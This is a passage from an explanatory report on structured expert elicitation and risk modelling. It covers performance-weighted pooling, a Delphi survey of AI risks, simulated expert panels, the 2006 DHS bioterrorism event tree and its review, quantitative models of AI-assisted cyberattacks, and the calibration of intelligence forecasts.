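| Low value, median and high value (days) | 2, 8, 20 | 14, 20, 28 | 20, 25, 30 |
| True seed answers in each bin | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 1, 4 |
| Calibration score | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| Information score | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Weight | 83% | 17% | 0.03% |
| Chance of more than 20 days | 5% | 50% | 95% |

For A, T is 20 × (0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45)), or 2.1, and a perfectly calibrated expert would do that badly or worse 55% of the time. C gives the narrowest ranges, but seven of the ten true answers fell outside them. The chance that supplies run out is 50% with equal weights and about 13% with performance weights. If the ministry buys extra supplies whenever the chance exceeds 25%, it would buy them under equal weights but not under performance weights.

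### How well performance weights work

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights beat equal weights in all but one of 33 studies when tested on the same questions used to set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) argues that earlier tests of this kind can't show that the weights also work for other questions.

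Cross-validation is a fairer test. Researchers set the weights using 80% of the seed questions, score the pooled answers on the rest, and repeat this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions, and performance weights did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, a result this uneven would occur about once in five million tries.

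Performance weights scored higher overall because they produced narrower ranges. They were less well calibrated, with an average calibration score of 0.43 on the held-back questions, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. The researchers also ranked the methods by calibration multiplied by information, and the weights are designed to increase that same product. A government that mainly wants to avoid surprises could reasonably prefer equal weights.

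The weights can also be unstable. In a study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, the researchers tried 560 ways of holding back three questions. Eight experts received weight in at least one of these trials, and seven of them ranged from no weight to all of it. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method in general, not any particular set of weights.

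An easier improvement is to ask for ranges and pool whole distributions instead of averaging best guesses. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true answer was 200, and the average of their medians was 533. The pooled distributions had medians close to 200, with or without performance weights. Across all the studies, most of the gain came from pooling. Averaging medians typically produced errors 46% larger than pooling with equal weights did, and 65% larger than pooling with performance weights did.

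Even cross-validation only uses one set of seed questions to predict results on another, whereas the government needs answers to the target questions. Hanea and Nane acknowledge that the model assumes experts who do well on the seed questions will do well on the target questions, and that researchers still don't know how well experts' skill carries over to a neighbouring field. It may not carry far, since *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical college did better than their students on technical questions but not on general knowledge.

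Cooke and colleagues reply that some experts are better judges of uncertainty, not just luckier on the seed questions. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times, which created artificial experts who differed only by chance. If luck explained the real differences, the real panel's average calibration would have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. This is good evidence that skill persists from one question to the next within a field, but much weaker support for using the weights to assess the risk of an unprecedented AI disaster, since no seed question could closely resemble one.

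The small number of seed questions is another weakness. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's calculation that it would take 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration. The median study of the 45 Calleo analysed had ten seed questions. Seeds are often related too, such as the number of terrorist attacks in eight regions in the same year, so one global surge can make every expert look bad on all of them. In Calleo's simulations with 30 related seeds, up to 39% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only 5% should have. In a real study of political violence, 21 seeds provided about as much information as 11 independent ones. All 15 experts who had answered every seed scored below 0.001, yet the standard procedure gave one of them 98% of the weight.

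This concentration is common because the procedure picks the cut-off that gives the pooled answer the best score on the seed questions. In the port example, a cut-off that excluded B would leave only A and reduce the pooled answer to 5%. Calleo's simulations suggest that assessors should not use a cut-off. On new questions, weights without a cut-off reduced errors by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights, while weights with the best-scoring cut-off reduced them little or not at all.

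### RAND's technology challenges

Structured elicitation can also produce a list of threats instead of a number. In *A Structured Elicitation Approach to Identify Technology-Based Challenges*, Mayer, Schmid and colleagues (2021) asked RAND's own experts what challenges new technology might pose to US forces in 2040. They used exploratory interviews to design an open survey, in which the experts nominated 40 challenges. The researchers merged these into 20, which the experts rated in a second survey on criteria such as the severity of the consequences and the urgency of investment.

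The ratings fell into three tiers. The experts thought the nine challenges in the top tier could have severe consequences and urgently needed spending on science and technology. The seven in the middle tier might also have severe consequences but needed the spending less urgently, and the four in the bottom tier did not stand out on any criterion. The split between the top and middle tiers helps a budget holder see which potentially severe threats need money now and which can wait. However, the tiers contain no probabilities to score, and every expert worked for RAND, so a blind spot there could have affected both the nominations and the ratings.

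### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a much larger Delphi study between September and November 2025. They recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries, partly through referrals and an open sign-up form, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. The experts rated up to 24 risks, skipping those outside their expertise, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by September 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they take "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones.

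The top level, "catastrophic", covered any of several outcomes. They included more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, global democratic collapse and a total surveillance state. With no new measures, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. These are the averages for four of the five risks they rated most severe:

| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
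|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition to develop AI | 16.6% | 7% |

Even with pragmatic measures, every risk stayed at 5% or higher, including exposure to toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups of people. If the 18 risks were independent, a 10% chance for each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated and they never asked about the combined chance. Some risks also overlap, so an AI-designed bioweapon could count under two headings.

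The scale probably explains part of these high figures. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of the world's yearly output. US agencies typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million, which would make a million deaths at least a hundred times worse than the financial threshold. A risk could therefore count as catastrophic because of financial losses that a large economy would absorb. Having five boxes to fill may also have raised the numbers, because people tend to put something in each one. An expert with no opinion who divided the points evenly would give catastrophe 20%, close to the highest average in the study. Saeri and colleagues also report that their experts differed sharply over the chance of catastrophe, which an average hides. If nine experts say 2% and one says 80%, the mean is almost 10%.

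The threshold also greatly affects comparisons between estimates. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a far stricter threshold, about 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The two sets of estimates don't contradict each other, because they use different definitions, but a minister who saw both without those definitions would be badly misled.

The study's main text gives only the final ratings, so readers can't tell how much the experts changed their answers between rounds, or whether the feedback made the result much different from that of a single survey. The feedback consisted of charts of the group's answers and anonymous comments, some with AI-written summaries. The experts' own earlier answers were already filled in, which saved time but may have discouraged changes.

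The ranking is a weak guide to priorities, because the top five risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on the five-point severity scale and the uncertainty ranges around their chances of catastrophe overlap. The answers about responsibility are clearer. For most risks, the experts put the main responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. But the experts were not asked which measures would work, and each had to imagine what "pragmatic" ones might be, so a regulator could learn from the study that they expect action but not what to require.

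### Panels of simulated experts

Language models could make panels far cheaper. In Lorenz and Fritz's method, five copies of a model each receive the same evidence and a different expert persona, then answer separately and give reasons. Another copy summarises the answers without attributing them, and the five then revise their answers.

Lorenz and Fritz tested the estimates on three benchmarks that measure how well AI agents find and exploit security flaws. They hid one success rate at a time, showed the panel the others and asked it to estimate the missing figure. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models of 2025, the estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was about five percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for a guess based on the average of the other figures. The panels' uncertainty ranges were less reliable, containing the true rate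 only 39% to 80% of the time.

This test used a single round, so it can't show whether simulated experts benefit from each other's feedback. Performance also depended on knowledge of the agents being compared. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two, and most of the improvement returned once they revealed the agents. Knowing which AI system is stronger is a different skill from estimating how likely a criminal gang is to attack a hospital.

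For questions like that, Lorenz and Fritz compared the simulated panels with three human panels, two on AI-assisted cyberattacks and one on sea-level rise. The simulated and human panels agreed on most quantities and differed most on distant projections and open-ended counts. This agreement doesn't show that the simulated panels are accurate, because nobody knows the true answers. Models also learn from much of the same literature that the experts read, so both can repeat the same mistake. Five personas of one model are also likely to share errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the five together are only as reliable as 1.2 independent experts.

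Even so, disagreement between the panels can reveal unclear questions. One simulated panel gave systematically different answers from the human experts about a ransomware attack, and Lorenz and Fritz used its written reasoning to trace the gap to an ambiguous question. After they clarified the wording, the simulated estimates aligned with the human ones. An assessor could run a panel like this before a human study to find and fix unclear questions.

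## Risk models built on expert estimates

The main reason to build a risk model is that experts can often judge one step of a disaster, such as whether a criminal could break into a network, more easily than the chance of the whole disaster. The model combines estimates of the separate steps. The US government built a very large risk model for bioterrorism in 2006, then argued with the model's reviewers about its flaws. Researchers who now model AI-assisted cyberattacks face several of the same problems.

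### How an event tree works

An event tree starts from one event and branches wherever things could go differently. Each branch has a probability, which may depend on the branches before it. A path from the start of the tree to one of its ends is a scenario. Multiplying the probabilities along the path gives the chance of that scenario, and multiplying again by the harm gives its contribution to the risk:

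Risk = the sum over all paths of (product of the branch probabilities × consequence)

In a hypothetical example, experts estimate a 10% chance that a group attempts an attack this year and a 20% chance that an attempt succeeds. A successful attack kills 10 people if the emergency response is fast and 100 if it is slow, and the experts estimate a 30% chance that it is slow.

| Path | Probability | Deaths | Contribution |
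|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Attempt fails | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Attempt succeeds, fast response | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.014 | 10 | 0.14 |
| Attempt succeeds, slow response | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006 | 100 | 0.60 |

The risk is 0.74 expected deaths a year, although in 98 years out of 100 nobody would die. The slow-response path is the least likely of the tree's four paths but accounts for 81% of the risk. If the government could make every response fast, the risk would fall to 0.2 expected deaths a year, which is a reason to spend money on emergency services.

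Engineers developed these methods for nuclear reactors in the 1970s. Unlike reactor parts, terrorists may well respond to a new defense by looking for another way to attack, and this difference became the main subject of dispute about the bioterrorism model.

### The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment of 2006

In April 2004 a presidential directive required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years to guide spending on research, planning and preparedness. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes the first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment (BTRA), which Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, completed for DHS in 2006. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents, 27 natural and one engineered, by the risk that terrorists would use them to kill people in the United States.

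The department then asked the National Academies' National Research Council to review the method. *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of that 2008 review, lists 17 stages in the event tree, from a group's first decision to act, through its choices and preparations, to the attack and its detection. At several stages, the authorities have a chance to stop the plot. In briefing slides released with its reply to the review, DHS (2008) reported more than 35 million paths for anthrax alone.

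Experts supplied the branch probabilities, with a range for each to express their uncertainty. The team first asked about the options one at a time, starting with how likely terrorists were to choose the first, then how likely they were to choose the second if they rejected the first. Experts found this difficult, so the team let them divide the probability among all the options at once. A computer then drew 500 sets of branch probabilities from the ranges and solved the tree with each set.

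Terrorists could choose an agent at 32 points in the tree, with 28 options at each, so the model needed 896 probabilities. The team had intelligence analysts rank the agents once, mainly by how familiar terrorists were with them, instead of asking for every probability. Battelle's staff separately scored the agents' characteristics. The team combined the ranking with the scores, giving somewhat more weight to the ranking, and scaled the results to fill in the probabilities throughout the tree.

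In *Review of BTRA Modeling*, Washburn (2008), a retired professor of operations research who reviewed the model for the committee, found this step troubling. Washburn thought experts might interpret the request for "known preferences of terrorists" differently. If an expert had already allowed for an agent's lethality, the model would also adjust for it again. Both problems mattered because the choice of agent strongly affected the ranking.

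The main product was a chart of the expected deaths from each agent, with a range around each figure. The team first divided every figure by the total risk, so that the 28 averages added up to 1. A reader could see that one agent made up, say, a fifth of the total, but not whether the total was ten deaths a year or ten thousand. This also made the chart impossible to check against events, because shares of a total don't indicate how many attacks to expect. No biological attack with mass casualties took place from 2006 to 2010, the period the assessment covered, but this could not show whether the chart was right.

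### Errors and excess detail

In an interim report in early 2007, the Research Council's committee called the method adequate but incomplete. Its final report advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until the department corrected it. In a long reply to a draft, DHS (2008) rejected that conclusion and disputed most of the reasons for it.

One mathematical error was beyond dispute. The model allowed for a group that, after a successful attack, keeps attacking until it fails. If each further attack has a chance r of succeeding, the expected number of successful attacks is 1/(1 − r), but the assessment gave it as 1 + r/(1 + r)². When r is 0.9, the correct answer is 10, while the assessment's formula gives 1.25 and Battelle's attempted correction gives 91.

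DHS admitted the mistake but argued that it had no effect on the results, because the formula changed only how often attacks happened and dividing by the total risk would cancel the error out. That argument works only if the error affects every agent equally. In the tree, however, the type of group affected both the chance of repeat attacks and the choice of target, which affected the choice of agent. Suppose agent X appeals to groups whose further attacks have a 50% chance of success, and agent Y to groups that never attack twice. Counting only first attacks, X has a risk of 10 and Y a risk of 15. The right formula doubles X's risk to 20, above Y's, but the faulty one raises it only to 12.2, still below Y's. The department also said that the error changed absolute risk by a factor of two at most. If so, only agents with fairly similar risks could have swapped ranks.

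The committee also objected to the way the computer drew branch probabilities from the experts' ranges. The department replied that the probabilities always added up to 1, as they should. Washburn agreed and thought the averages were right too, but he found that most of the ranges the computer used were not the ones the experts had given. This flaw could distort the uncertainty shown around each agent but not the order of the averages. The department found only one other alleged error in the draft, about a sampling technique, and argued reasonably that it was a misunderstanding. The committee's claim of widespread errors therefore looks exaggerated, although the department was too quick to dismiss the error it admitted as harmless.

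A broader complaint was that the model had more detail than the evidence could support. The committee wanted experts to give one probability for each branch instead of a range, because the range makes no difference to the average. Suppose an expert thinks an attack is equally likely to have a 10% or a 30% chance of success. If success would kill 100 people, the expected toll is 20 deaths, the same as with a single estimate of 20%.

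DHS answered that the ranges showed leaders how uncertain the ranking was, and that without them leaders would have trusted a numbered list. This is a good reason to keep the ranges, but as Washburn pointed out, the chart showed only the experts' uncertainty about the probabilities, not the variation in what might happen. In the example, it would show a range of 10 to 30 expected deaths, although the real toll would be either 0 or 100. The gap between the range shown and the possible tolls is widest for contagious diseases, which may fizzle out or spread across the country. The full assessment included curves that gave the chance of exceeding any given death toll, but a busy official would probably have looked at the ranking instead.

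The committee also called the equations for the spread of disease too complex for the available data. The department replied that the committee had reviewed the wrong equations, which came from a briefing on plans for the 2008 edition. The 2006 assessment had used equations of that type for only the six contagious agents. The department also showed that important passages in the draft closely followed an email from an epidemiologist who had heard most of one briefing and never read the assessment.

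These faults in the review were embarrassing, but the criticism still applied to the planned edition. The committee also gave a good example. After 2001, several leading modellers studied how to respond to a smallpox attack. Despite having good data from past epidemics, they disagreed for years, until they realized they were making different assumptions about when patients become infectious and how fast health authorities would act. Battelle's team drew its figures from more than 2,800 articles, but articles about past outbreaks can't settle how quickly officials would respond to a future attack.

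### Attackers who adapt

The committee's most important objection was that the tree treated terrorists' decisions like machine failures. Experts set the probability of each choice in advance, and it stayed the same even if the government strengthened its defences or scientists found that an agent was far more dangerous than they had thought. The committee argued that the analysis should produce these probabilities rather than take them from experts.

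A small example shows why this matters for spending. A terrorist group can carry out attack A, which would cost the country 100, or attack B, which would cost 60. Experts give A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. The government can afford only one of two measures. The first protects the target of A and cuts the cost of that attack to 20. The second improves the emergency response and halves the cost of both attacks.

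| | No new measure | Protect against A | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of A | 100 | 20 | 50 |
| Cost of B | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Expected cost if choices stay at 0.7 and 0.3 | 88 | 32 | 44 |
| Cost if the attacker picks the more harmful attack | 100 | 60 | 50 |

An event tree treats the attacker's choices as fixed probabilities. On that assumption, protecting against A reduces the expected cost by 56, from 88 to 32, while an alternative response reduces it by only 44. If the attacker can switch to B, protecting against A reduces the expected cost by only 40, from 100 to 60, while the alternative reduces it by 50. An official who relied on the event tree against an adaptive attacker would therefore choose the wrong measure and estimate the remaining risk at 32 instead of 60.

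DHS replied that intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims and abilities when they gave their probabilities. That may have made the original 0.7 and 0.3 more accurate, but those numbers still stay the same when the defences change. DHS's second reply was stronger. The committee's alternative assumes that terrorists know which attack would do the most damage, which even the US government can't always predict after years of modelling. The harm that terrorists expect to cause is what matters, and nobody has much data on it.

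The example can also allow for ignorance. Suppose the attacker prefers A and has a probability s of noticing the new protection and switching to B. The expected loss with that protection is 20(1 − s) + 60s = 20 + 40s, which exceeds the 50 expected under the better response only if s is above 0.75. The government should protect against A unless it is more than 75% sure that the attacker would notice and switch. Intelligence analysts could at least try to estimate that probability, which would be more useful than debating whether terrorists are intelligent.

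The department also polled seven prominent risk analysts. Five agreed with a note it had commissioned, which defended event trees as a useful tool for terrorism risk. The other two had reservations about relying on event trees alone, but wanted to add other methods and keep using probabilities. According to the letter that DHS attached to its reply, the seven did not necessarily know the 2006 assessment and were commenting on event trees in general. Their answers are a fair argument against banning event trees from terrorism analysis, but they don't show that the department had used one well. Even the commissioned note supports much of the committee's case, since it says that analysts must reassess the probabilities of attack whenever the government introduces a new defence.

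Some of the committee's own arguments were weak. Five of its members, Parnell and colleagues, claimed that a tree built before September 2001 would have made that month's attacks look insignificant, because experts would have multiplied several small probabilities together. But small probabilities on single paths don't by themselves make a threat look insignificant, because the tree adds up many paths and compares each threat with others that the same experts judged in the same way. The tree would have been wrong if the experts had underestimated the chance of such an attack. A model of a calculating terrorist could also have missed the attack if nobody had thought to list it as an option.

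The committee proposed three replacements. The first is a decision tree in which terrorists and the government make choices and chance determines the rest. The second has three levels, in which the government invests in defences, the attacker sees them and picks a target, and the government responds with whatever it has bought. The third is a game-theory model that allows for random variation in the damage. The committee acknowledged that assuming a capable attacker would produce an estimate that errs on the high side. For choosing between defences, it is probably best to run both kinds of model and look closely at any measure that does well in only one.

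### A ranking that could not guide spending

The directive had asked for a guide to investment, but the committee did not think a ranking of agents could provide one. It imagined a cheap detector for biological agents, as common as a smoke alarm, that would cut expected deaths from every agent to a third of their previous level. The figures in the assessment's chart would not change, because each agent's share of the total would stay the same.

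The department replied that it had explained the calculation to the committee at their first meeting and that its customers in the White House wanted relative risks. It said it could also show absolute figures at "a push of a button". Although the committee was wrong to say that nobody had explained the method, the department's reply doesn't address the larger problem. Relative risks can help divide a fixed budget between agents, but they can't show how large the budget should be or whether last year's spending did any good.

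Washburn also noted that ranking agents one by one hides the value of measures that would work against all contagious diseases at once. Most contagious agents ranked low individually, so a reader going down the list would see little reason to buy such a measure. Ranking measures by deaths prevented per dollar would avoid this problem and give a named official something to choose. Parnell and colleagues add that the software made it hard for officials outside the team to test different measures themselves.

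The department accepted some of this. It corrected the faulty formula for the 2008 edition and added indirect economic losses and damage to agriculture and the environment. It had also planned to consult a wider group of experts and to ask them about target and agent in both orders, since terrorists might choose either first. It budgeted for work on decision models starting in the 2009 financial year. But the 2008 edition still reported relative risks, on a slightly different scale that a committee member had helped to design. Parnell and colleagues, who had heard the plans for that edition, thought that none of the changes would alter the committee's findings.

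### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

The Government Accountability Office audited 17 assessments by US agencies of AI risks to critical infrastructure and found that none measured both harm and probability. Without both, an agency can't multiply them to estimate expected harm, so it can't compare a rare disaster with a frequent minor problem.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a way to estimate both. Their team, at the research organisation SaferAI, works in six steps:

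1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. For cyberattacks there were 560 combinations, which the team cut to nine.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that an expert can estimate.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world without AI, using incident reports and other past data.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do. The team uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
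5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Draw values from the experts' ranges many times to produce a range for the total risk.

For a cyberattack, the calculation is:

Expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product of the chances of completing each step, since the attacker must complete them all. Small changes therefore compound. If AI raises each of the four quantities by 20%, the damage slightly more than doubles. Similarly, a team that overestimates each quantity by 50% will overestimate the damage by a factor of about five.

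To test whether reviewers would catch bad figures, the team sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of them deliberately false and backed by false reasons. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but a test with one reviewer and three planted errors can't show how often subtler mistakes would go unnoticed.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports results for nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of them, a model of ransomware attacks on small businesses. The team approached 43 experts, nine of whom took part, and followed the IDEA protocol. In each round, every expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, with a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates.

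The levels came from two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench uses real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The team focused on two settings, the best results of late 2025 (55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench) and an AI system that could solve every task. The estimates are tied to tasks instead of products, so an assessor can look up the estimates for a new AI system without convening another panel. But the scale can't distinguish between AI systems that solve all the tasks.

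The nine experts expected AI to increase the damage from these attacks in both settings, and by more for the stronger system. The average of their combined distribution was higher than three-quarters of its values because a minority of very high values pulled it up. The experts disagreed most about the number of attackers and the damage they would do. One apparently overlooked the figure for a world without AI and gave an estimate a third as large. Another gave the same answer at every level of AI capability.

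For the other eight scenarios, the team used a panel of five simulated experts, all versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the ransomware model, where a comparison was possible, the simulated panel's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied, the humans' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times as large as the simulated panel's. A regulator with a damage limit could therefore reach opposite decisions depending on which panel it used.

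In seven of the nine scenarios, the models gave a higher risk with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. In the other two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the risk fell. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way, which is possible. But Murray and colleagues also found a flaw in the procedure that would lower the result even if AI made no difference. For quantities without a natural upper limit, the model calculates the average as

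(lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) / 6

Suppose the estimate without AI has a best guess of 10 attackers, with limits of 2 and 108. The long upper tail raises the average to 25. If the simulated experts keep the best guess at 10 but narrow the limits to 5 and 15, the average falls to 10, although nobody has predicted fewer attackers. The simulated panel often narrowed ranges in this way, so the two decreases are weak evidence that AI hinders anyone, and some of the increases may be too small.

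The models also separate the contributions of the four quantities. If AI doubles the number of attackers and makes each attempt 1.5 times as likely to succeed, the damage triples. The method divides the rise in proportion to the logarithms of 2 and 1.5, attributing 63% to the extra attackers and 37% to the better success rate. No single quantity was the main cause across the nine scenarios, and attempts per attacker was never the largest. A company deciding whether to prepare for more attacks or for better ones would need the result for the kind of attack it faces.

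Like the bioterrorism tree, the cyber models let only one side adapt. Their attackers improve with AI while the defenders do nothing new, whereas in the tree the defences changed and the attackers' choices stayed fixed. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, which may hold for a year or so but is less plausible over longer periods. The models also assume that attackers can get round every safeguard on an AI system, so a developer can't use them to estimate how much a better safeguard would help.

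Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and think the relative results are more useful for setting priorities. They also offer a way to prove the models wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly figures show no change, its estimates need revision. This would test the model's calibration, which was never possible with the bioterrorism ranking. But it would detect only large errors, because many victims hide attacks and ransom payments vary so much from year to year that they could easily obscure a predicted rise of 30%.

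### Problems that modellers have not solved

Regulators are already asking for models like these. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for developers of the most advanced systems to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but does not define the term. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that the field has not agreed on a definition either. Murray co-wrote the paper, so it is partly an assessment of his own team's approach.

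The paper groups the open questions under five headings: how to structure a model, how much it should cover, how to gather evidence from experts and tests, how to check and update it, and who should be responsible for it. Coverage is especially hard for AI. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but a general-purpose AI system has too many uses for anyone to make such a list. The nine cyber scenarios do not add up to the total risk from cyberattacks, which a government would want to know before allowing a company to release a new system. Adding scenarios would help, but each one takes up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the relevant field.

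Murray and colleagues ask experts about average damage, which they acknowledge probably underestimates the risk when a few extreme events cause most of the harm. They recommend modelling such events separately. Their models also leave out some links between quantities, such as the tendency for more criminals to try an attack once it becomes more likely to succeed.

Jackson and colleagues argue that better mathematics will not be enough without independent evaluation, institutions that keep the models up to date, and tiered disclosure, in which some readers see more than others. The dispute over the bioterrorism assessment is a good argument for tiered disclosure. The assessment was secret, and according to DHS, the outside scientists who checked the committee's report before publication could not read the document it criticised, so they could not tell which side was describing the model correctly.

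## Forecasts in intelligence reports

Assessors can rarely check a ranking of biological agents or a model of future cyberattacks against events. Intelligence forecasts are easier to check, because a single office can make hundreds a year and the outcomes of most are known within months. Researchers who scored six years of Canadian forecasts found them accurate and a little too cautious, but surveys of national security officials have found severe overconfidence. In 2002, US analysts misjudged Iraq's weapons. A government that relies on its analysts needs to know whether to expect accuracy or overconfidence from them.

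### How agencies write an estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate is the joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies on a question such as whether one country will invade another. *Words of Estimative Probability*, by Sherman Kent, describes how the agencies produced one in 1951. Staff at the Office of National Estimates wrote a draft from the agencies' written contributions, and about twenty specialists worked on it. A board oversaw the near-final text, and a committee of the agencies then revised and approved it. In Canada, a single analyst drafts a forecast, usually after consulting other experts and officials, and has to defend it to a manager.

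US analysts must also follow Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published as *Analytic Standards* (2015). It requires them to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, consider other explanations and say when a judgement has changed since the last report. They may not avoid a hard judgement for fear of being wrong. Each agency must review its reports against these standards, but the directive doesn't require anyone to count how many forecasts came true.

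The directive also forbids analysts to shape a judgement to support a policy. An estimate can explain what a threat means for the country, but others choose the response. Even a very accurate estimate can therefore rarely be acted on until another office connects it to a decision.

### Words that stand for numbers

The 1951 estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, far higher than the planners had assumed. He then asked the other board members, who had all approved the phrase, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

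Such a misunderstanding can make a good forecast worse than no forecast. If the chance of an attack is 80%, a reader who understands this has an expected Brier score of 0.16. A reader who takes the phrase to mean 20% has an expected score of 0.52, about twice as bad as the 0.25 for a reader who knows nothing and assumes 50%.

Kent and a colleague drew up a table of five terms, in which "probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. They wanted to reserve "possible", with no adjective, for events whose odds nobody could estimate. That would suit some warnings about new technology, such as those of the AI catastrophe that Willis and colleagues called "deeply uncertain". But Kent cautioned that readers would stop noticing the word if analysts used it too often. Colleagues he nicknamed "poets" objected that he was giving language false precision, and he gave up hope of an agreed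 vocabulary.

Both the US and the UK now have one. The British scale comes from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| US term | Range | UK term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
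| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The gaps between the British ranges discourage arguments over whether a chance is 20% or 21%. The government prefers words because most intelligence doesn't rest on quantitative data and a figure such as 55% might look too precise. It chose terms that match the average reader's understanding as closely as possible. Even so, "realistic possibility" is the kind of phrase Kent wanted to ban, and a minister who hasn't seen the scale could easily take it to mean 15%. The lowest band is the least helpful for catastrophes, because "remote chance" covers both a risk of one in 25 and a risk of one in 10,000.

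Analysts in both countries also rate their confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. An analyst can say with high confidence that a coin has an even chance of landing heads. Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Confidence and likelihood are still related, as the US National Intelligence University (NIU) shows with a deliberately nonsensical example in which an analyst is almost certain that one country will invade another tomorrow but has low confidence in that judgement.

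### The Canadian forecasts

Alan Barnes ran the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. He gave his analysts a fixed set of terms with numerical equivalents, such as 10% for "very unlikely" and 90% for "almost certain". The numbers appeared only in internal drafts, not in the finished reports sent to officials. Mandel and Barnes used the drafts to score the forecasts that 15 analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011.

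The reports contained 3,881 judgements. The study left out conditional forecasts ("if X happens, Y is likely"), which made up about 15% of these, and explanations of past or current events, which made up 25%. Of the remaining 2,315 forecasts, 1,943 had a numerical probability. The others used words such as "could" or "might", which were too vague to convert. Two experts from outside the division coded what had happened. As a check, they both coded the same 50 forecasts and agreed on 90%. After dropping unclear outcomes and a few forecasts with missing data or several authors, Mandel and Barnes had 1,514 to score.

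In 94% of cases, the forecast was on the right side of 50%. The average Brier score was 0.074, which splits into the three parts explained earlier:

0.240 (outcome variance) − 0.182 (discrimination) + 0.016 (calibration error) = 0.074

The forecasts explained 76% of the variance in outcomes (a measure called discrimination), compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by Philip Tetlock. Leaving out the vague cases had little effect on the score, which rose to 0.090 when Mandel and Barnes added the ambiguous outcomes with partial marks, and to 0.097 when they treated every "could" and "might" as 50%.

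The paper gives no score for a forecaster who always predicted no change, which would have been a useful comparison. Many of the forecasts may have predicted no change, as did one published example, which gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

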